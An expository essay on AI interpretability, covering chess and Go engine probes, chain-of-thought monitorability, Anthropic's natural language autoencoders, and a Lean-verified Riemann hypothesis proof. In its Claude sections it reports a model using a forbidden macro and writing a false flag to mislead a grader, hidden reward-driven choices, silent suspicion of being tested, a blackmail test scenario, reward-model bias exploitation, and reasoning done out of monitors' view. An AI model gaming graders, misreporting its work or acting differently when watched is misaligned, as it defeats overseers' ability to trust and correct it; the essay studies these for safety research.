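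The researchers repeated this for each of the network's 20 main layers and for versions saved during a million steps of training. The probes detected many of the concepts poorly until about step 32,000, then improved quickly. They typically did better with each layer up to about the tenth, then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues also measured how well different concepts predicted the network's estimate of who was winning. The number and value of the pieces mattered first, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about training step 32,000. By step 128,000, the piece values that best matched the network's estimates were close to the ones people use.

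Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions without a probe. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 16,000 misjudged the value of pieces and lost them in bad exchanges, and that the version from step 32,000 had largely overcome this. Later versions were better at judging which attacks on a king would succeed. An expert could therefore follow much of AlphaZero's development by reading its games, at least while it was making mistakes that people recognise.

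The researchers also used an automatic method to look for patterns in the later layers, but could not explain most of what it found. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report something similar for another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. Probes can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it.

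AlphaZero's openings also show a clear quirk. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four networks trained from different random starting settings. Two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative a probability of 86% to 89%. All four had learned to win at chess, so the goal of winning can't explain why they differed. Someone who knows which reply a network favours can use that to predict its reply in the next game without knowing how the habit arose.

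### Looking ahead without a search

KataGo seems to imitate planning without doing any when its search is switched off, but there is evidence that a chess network can do some planning internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the program's search and gave the network about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represented the rook move when it chose the knight move.

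The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which made this easier to test. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network became less likely to choose the right move, the original activations for that square had held information it used to choose that move.

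The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations after the tenth layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Doing the same for the most important square other than this one, the first move's destination and the altered square would reduce it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random connections. The network therefore seems both to contain this information and to use it. Arghal and colleagues could not show both for their agent's map of the grid.

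Jenner and colleagues used hard puzzles with one best line, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also did not test whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly from position to position.

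Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) translated each layer's activations into move probabilities. In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network's final choice was a different one. The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. The part of the network that estimates who is winning rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of these puzzles.

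Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they steered the network away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. That figure isn't conclusive by itself, because pushing the network towards aggression should help wherever the aggressive move is right. But it fits the other evidence, including a shift in the late layers towards concepts such as king safety. AlphaGo's moves stopped looking cautious once people considered what it was maximising. The caution of Leela's policy network can't be explained by its objective in the same way, because the training target would have put almost all its weight on the winning move.

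People can easily understand "it finds the sacrifice and then plays safe", but they could not have learned from the network's moves that it finds the sacrifice. They also can't improve the network by stopping it at a middle layer. In a tournament between the layers, the middle ones had ratings of about 1,000 to 1,100, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

### Finding ideas that human games lack

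Researchers had mostly looked for ideas that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't. They had some reason to expect such ideas, because AlphaZero's activations in one late layer varied in 8,269 independent ways on positions from its own games, but in only 7,857 on positions from grandmasters' games.

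To find candidate concepts, they went through three steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's games for positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not.
2. They ran AlphaZero's search on each position, and kept the line it judged best and several worse ones.
3. They had a computer look for a short list of weights on the activations that gave the best line a higher score than the worse ones at every step. Each such list counts as a concept.

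Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are 2, 5 and 1 on the best line and 2, 3 and 4 on a worse one. A positive weight on the second activation would score the best line higher, since 5 is more than 3. So would a negative weight on the third, since −1 is more than −4. If another worse line has 2, 6 and 4, only the weight on the third still scores the best line highest. The more lines the computer compares, the less likely it is to pick out an accidental difference.

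Many candidates were still useless or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each could be taught to another AI. For each one, they collected positions where AlphaZero's best line fitted the concept. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

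Next, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on human games and then on its own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of those left. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. "Novel" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, as measured in AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster could still know the idea but rarely get to use it.

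In one of the resulting positions, White has a queen and rooks ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

### Four grandmasters and about fifty puzzles

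Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, nearly always with four puzzles per concept. In the first phase they looked for the best move in each puzzle, and in the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In the third they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

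| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth got only one more puzzle right. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

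With so few puzzles per concept, a slightly easier set in the third phase could produce a gain by itself. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents systematic bias, but one set could still be easier by chance. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12, which seems too small. The usual formula gives about 0.32 even if the eight rises were as similar as possible and both falls were of one puzzle. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than if the standard error were 0.12.

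The study also describes no control group of players. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the grandmasters learned to distrust the natural move after seeing a dozen surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players this strong already look for unusual ideas. To test this, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison for the AI student, which learned much faster from the selected positions than from random ones. But the selected positions also improved its play on random ones, so at least some of what it learned was general, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

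### What the players did for themselves

Before the grandmasters saw any puzzles, AlphaZero had played the games and calculated the lines, an optimisation program had found the concepts, and an AI student had helped filter out the bad ones. The grandmasters could not have chosen these examples themselves, because they didn't know which concepts they lacked. AlphaZero's moves also counted as the correct answers, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to agree with it.

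In the final phase, though, the players had to recognise without help when each idea applied, having seen only a few examples of it with no name or description. This is harder than finding a line of play convincing, and to the extent that they passed, they learned more than the lines they had been shown.

Biddulph (2025), in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, distinguishes knowing how to carry out a strategy from knowing why it works. The puzzles mainly test knowing how. One grandmaster failed all four of the first puzzles for a concept, then later solved two of the four new ones. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king, which makes it worth giving up White's queen a few moves later. In another, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn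 sacrifice in front of White's own king.

People can follow each of these plans once they see the moves. The grandmaster explained the queen move sensibly, noting which squares it protected and what it prevented, but found the pawn advance "not natural". The idea the two plans share is much harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as exploiting tactical weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, and warn that this may not capture everything. The grandmaster may have learned to recognise a pattern that neither the player nor the researchers can define.

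Biddulph points out that an AI may have no explanation for why its strategy works either, if training has given it rules of thumb that succeed. AlphaZero would then have no deeper explanation to pass on. He also expects that instructions detailed enough to work in every situation would usually have to include the reasons. On that view, a larger set of varied puzzles would test the grandmasters' understanding of the concept better than asking them to describe it.

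### Are Go moves harder to explain?

The philosopher Zack Garrett is less hopeful about Go. In *Explaining Go* (2023), he argues that models generally become harder to explain as they become more accurate, citing programs such as AlphaGo and KataGo as excellent examples. After comparing several theories of explanation, he concludes that an AI is unlikely to explain its Go moves in a way that meets four principles for explainable AI.

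Explanations of Go programs have improved somewhat since AlphaGo's matches. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how the network in Leela Zero, another program that learned by playing itself, evaluates a *ladder*. In a ladder, the attacker forces the defender to extend a chain of stones diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured. If another of the defender's stones is in the way, the chain can escape. Across 50 pairs of positions, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked. The researchers traced this difference to a small part of the network, especially one channel very early in it.

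The researchers chose ladders because beginners can understand them and a simple procedure can work them out. The result doesn't explain the whole-board judgements that make a Go program strong, which Garrett has most reason to worry about. But the researchers also suggest that general rules may be more useful in Go than in chess, because Go stones are all alike and the same shapes recur across a larger board. If so, Go networks might contain more ideas that people could learn.

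The chess study shows that people may be able to learn from a superhuman player that doesn't explain its moves, if researchers can find good examples. It does not refute Garrett, because AlphaZero did not explain its moves to anyone. A similar study with Go professionals would need a program that handles rings of stones correctly, or the professionals might learn its mistakes. They could also learn only part of its skill. Even after their lessons, the chess grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in 27 of 51 puzzles, and in a real game they would have had to take those moves on trust.

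## Claude's internal activity: translating it into text by machine

The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from, but people who want to know why Claude gave an answer can often start by reading its chain of thought, without any tool. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in checking these texts for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

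A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next word. On a long problem, it writes intermediate results and uses them in later steps, so its chain of thought can be informative. If it can solve a problem within its layers, it doesn't need to write anything useful.

By late 2026, models could solve much harder problems this way. AISI gave them maths problems and let them write only the answer. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without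 writing out its reasoning.

Training can also make the text less informative. If developers reward harmless-looking reasoning, even by accident, a model may learn to write that way without changing its behavior.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers anticipated. A model can skip the written steps without hiding anything, just as a person can do arithmetic in their head. But people now learn less from finding nothing suspicious in its chain of thought than they would have a year earlier.

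### Tracing the steps by hand

Researchers can also look for the steps that a model doesn't write down. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers first identified recognisable features in the activations, then worked out how those features affect each other. They call a group of interacting features a *circuit*.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By the end of the first line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme for the second.

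Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for one prompt, even one only tens of words long. At three hours each, a hundred short prompts would take one person more than seven working weeks. That person would also rely on a trained tool to find the features before starting to interpret them.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped start this line of research, had an older conjecture about how hard models would be to understand as they improved, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarized in 2019. On Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand because they do so little. Better models are harder to understand because their concepts are muddled versions of the ones people use. Near human level, models should become easier to understand again as their concepts become cleaner and more familiar. Once they surpass people,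 their concepts should become increasingly alien.

The chess results fit the last part of this conjecture fairly well, since researchers recognised many human concepts in AlphaZero but could not explain most of the patterns in its later layers. Whether it also applies to Claude is less clear, because Claude learned from human writing and its concepts may be closer to ours than those of a program that learned by playing itself. Even if every concept in Claude were familiar, though, nobody would have time to follow all the steps.

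### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic published a way to have a machine do the reading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in English and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. Training repeats the following steps:

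1. The researchers run some text through the original model, which stays fixed, and record the activation at one point in the text, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the *activation verbalizer*, receives a standard request to describe an activation, with the recorded numbers in place of one of the words. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the *activation reconstructor*, reads only those passages and produces a list of numbers of its own.
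4. An algorithm compares the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the original ones, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a close match.

If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstructed one, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report it as a *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

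Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, 3 and 1, and the mean activation was 1 and 1. Guessing the mean would give a squared error of (3 − 1)² = 4. If the reconstructor produced 2 and 1, its squared error would be (3 − 2)² = 1. If these errors were typical, the FVE would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed it many pieces of text and asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where each piece stopped. After this training, the pair typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

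### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The score depends only on whether the second copy can rebuild the numbers, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that scores well but means nothing to people. In some early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished versions for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. These changes would destroy most codes but keep the meaning. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the words' ordinary meaning.

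A false claim in a description can also help the reconstructor. In one test, the original text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentions. The name is still a strong hint that the subject is Korean history, so it probably helped. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the subject, then unrelated false claims. The pattern was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

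The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can add inferences of its own. If an activation represents a sad message sent late at night, the verbalizer might add that the writer is lonely, whether or not the original model had made that inference. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a small part of the activation could strongly affect what the model does next while barely affecting the score.

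### Do the descriptions match anything?

The researchers compared the descriptions with information they expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation when the text made it clear. They ran five such tests on autoencoders for three Claude models. Scores rose during training, though on one test the Opus 4.6 version improved only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they contain anything a reader of the text would miss.

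Editing a description gives better evidence, because it can show whether the model uses what the description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

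Pushing a model towards the word "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the difference into an activation as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random push of the same kind. The edit didn't specify which number to give, so the descriptions probably reflected something the model was using to choose.

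### Using it on Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. We couldn't predict this from what makes a good answer. In one case the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions of its internal activity referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it did so, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

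The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's native language from weak clues. This is a better explanation than a preference for speaking Russian, and it helped the researchers know where to look.

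In another test, they asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. They then used features to trace the circuit and found that the model had calculated the answer in advance and given it more weight than the tool's result.

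In a more troubling case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are small stored routines. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its program, which any reader of the program can see is false. According to the translation, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it. If that was its aim, we would predict similar false labels wherever the model expected a grader to look for them.

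### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers simulate dangerous situations to test how models would behave in them, which works only if a model behaves as it would in a real situation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which Claude could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

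To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random points in each response. They counted the model as suspecting a test if a grading program found a clear reference to one in any of the 50 translations. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of cases where it could do something destructive while programming, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

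Sampling 50 points in each response could inflate these figures. If the grading program wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than one in a thousand, at least for ordinary material. The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's own writing than in the descriptions, probably because few of the 50 points fell near the relevant sentence.

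Nobody knows what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They rewrote prompts from eleven tests to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also altered the activations directly, adding or subtracting the pattern that distinguishes a prompt about being tested from a similar one that isn't. The measure rose and fell as expected in all six tests where they tried both.

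These checks show that the verbalizer responds to something related to testing. They are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested, because a chemistry question can look like an exam without making the model suspicious. The researchers tried to make the grading program ignore descriptions that mentioned only the format, and two of them agreed with its grades on 97% of 186 descriptions. They still advise using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

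An earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested can change what it does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The experiment didn't use text descriptions of the activations, but changing activations can always have side effects.

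### Finding the aim behind the chocolate

The researchers also gave their tool to an agent auditing the model that puts chocolate in every recipe. That model had read invented documents about a paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models. Its trainers then taught it to exploit 47 of them. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting these biases, not just list its strange habits.

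Anthropic reports that agents that could use the autoencoder but could not search the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the autoencoder, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. But the autoencoder didn't help the agents find significantly more of the habits. When agents could search just the part of the data that contained the invented documents, they found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help.

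Even with the autoencoder, the agents failed at least 85% of the time, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have the added problem of not knowing which layer to choose. The useful descriptions came from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connects them.

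The connecting idea may also have come from the verbalizer rather than the model under investigation. The verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it had learned from the same invented documents. An activation about chocolate could have led the verbalizer to mention the Oxford paper even if the paper played no part in the original model's processing at that moment. Either way, the auditor finds out something true about what the model has learned. But if the verbalizer supplied the idea, the description is wrong about why the model added the chocolate.

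### A second way to read activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces another of Anthropic's methods, the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. This method doesn't need a second language model to write anything.

For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and averaged the effect over a thousand pieces of text. This gives a fixed table of numbers, *J*. The model already has its own table, *W*, for turning the final layer into a score for every word. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens calculates

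word scores = W × J × h

for an activation *h*, and people read the words with the highest scores. Averaging is important because a single text would show what the model is about to say there, while the average shows what the activation tends to make it say in general.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In safety tests, it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those patterns could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

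These findings broadly agree with the descriptions from natural language autoencoders. The verbalizer might invent a sentence about a grader because it sounds plausible, which a fixed calculation can't do. The calculation can still mislead in other ways, because its list contains only words the model handles as a single unit and is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text add a lot of noise to the average, and made a version that filters out most of them.

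The lens also misses processing that doesn't pass through words the model might say. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the part of Claude's activity that represents Spanish as a word it might say. Claude then answered a question that depended on the language with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but still continued a passage in good Spanish. Someone relying on the lens alone would have expected both to change. A reader discussing *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* similarly said that the lens shows which ideas are present but little about how the model computed them.

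### Giving up on the complete explanation

Both leading groups in this field have moved away from trying to explain a whole network. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in 2025, saying it had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. Most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and take many actions. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable one part, which makes it hard to tell what that part did.

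The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how well they reconstructed activations. It later concluded that relying on this measure had slowed its progress, because nobody knew how much understanding a somewhat smaller error represented. It learned more by testing the tools on specific tasks. For example, it had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends choosing a task with a clear result, such as finding a planted aim or predicting which change to a prompt will stop some behaviour, and trying the simplest method first. It doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could eventually work.

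Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda was blunter in an interview. By Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift in December 2026, and now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says this is partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because some have misbehaved in ways that Anthropic needs to explain. Investigations of that year's break-ins often depended on what a model was thinking when it acted. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text looks feasible. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its products are already based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a main line of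 defence.

In the online discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that asking for results within ten years would have discouraged Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online critique, argues that a field that rewards useful results will stop producing understanding. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor.

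Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both criticisms of their tool. But a tool that people don't understand can still lead them to some understanding, as this one did in the search for the cause of the Russian answers. That search could have failed, because the researchers might have found no malformed examples in the training data.

### Grounds for trusting the translator

Someone who reads a description of an activation sees only the verbalizer's account of it, so they need a reason to trust the verbalizer, which is itself a network that nobody fully understands. If a third model checks the verbalizer, they need a reason to trust that model too. Claude models did much of the checking in Anthropic's study: Haiku 4.5 judged which claims about the text were true, Sonnet 4.6 carried out the audit, and Opus 4.6 graded it. So that the checking didn't depend on models alone, the researchers read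 some of the material themselves, including 186 descriptions and 22 audit reports.

People can trust an instrument they don't understand if they can check it against a known value, such as by seeing whether a thermometer shows zero in melting ice. The verbalizer is harder to calibrate because the claims people can check are mostly about the text the model was reading, while they care about how the model interpreted it. The verbalizer often gets the text wrong, and its rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. General statements about the subject were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several neighbouring points in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use these patterns to decide what to believe about the model's thoughts, but they tested them only on claims about the text.

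They also suggest that the verbalizer might be honest even if the original model were deceptive, because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. This is reasonable to hope for information that makes up a large share of the activation, but if a model's secret plan changed only a few numbers slightly, the verbalizer would lose little reward by leaving it out. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for its own backdoor.

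Several checks don't require anyone to believe the verbalizer:

| Check | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the description with the text | The text contained no "white jacket", though a description quoted one | Anything the description claims about the model's thoughts |
| Change the prompt and watch the answer | Claude still answered in Russian without the vodka | What made it expect Russian |
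| Search the training data | The data contained English questions with foreign answers | How much of the behaviour those examples caused |
| Read the activations in another way | Circuit tracing showed that Claude had worked out 491 in advance | Whether the other method has faults of its own |
| Change the activations without using descriptions | Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse with its awareness of the test reduced | Whether the change had side effects |

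People can do the first two unaided. The last two need other tools, but those tools could wrongly support the description only if their errors happened to match it. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" falls in between, because it relies on the reconstructor to produce the new activation, but anyone can read the resulting poem.

All of these checks take time. A verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for records longer than about ten thousand tokens. Investigators have to choose which parts of a longer record to translate, and can then follow up whatever looks suspicious. People can also investigate an alarm from a monitor that runs while a model is working, but if the monitor fails to flag something unusual, they have no description to check.

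## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checked by computer before people understood it

People can fully check some of Claude's work without knowing anything about its thoughts, though nobody can fully check what a verbalizer writes about those thoughts. One example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. He published no paper. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

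Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

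The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis, and that all of them now hold unconditionally.

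### What the computers checked

A Lean proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, rewrites 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), and notes that this fits the definition of an even number. A small program called the *kernel* checks that the rules permit each step. If someone wrote 2mn instead of 2(m + n), the kernel would reject the proof. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding the whole argument. This is why, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* notes, people could check in a day what would normally take experts months or years.

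Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem people have in mind? The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, and experts had already vetted it.
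2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

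A proof can also assume too much. For example, an author could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists every axiom the proof depends on, and they are only the three that Lean proofs normally use. One of these treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found the same three axioms, and a separately written kernel checked all 1,484,729 items the theorems depend on without finding an error.

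The kernel is also a program and could have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Joachim Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner considers this worry theoretical, because he has not seen an agent try it without being asked. He still wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. On Sutherland's machine, it checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

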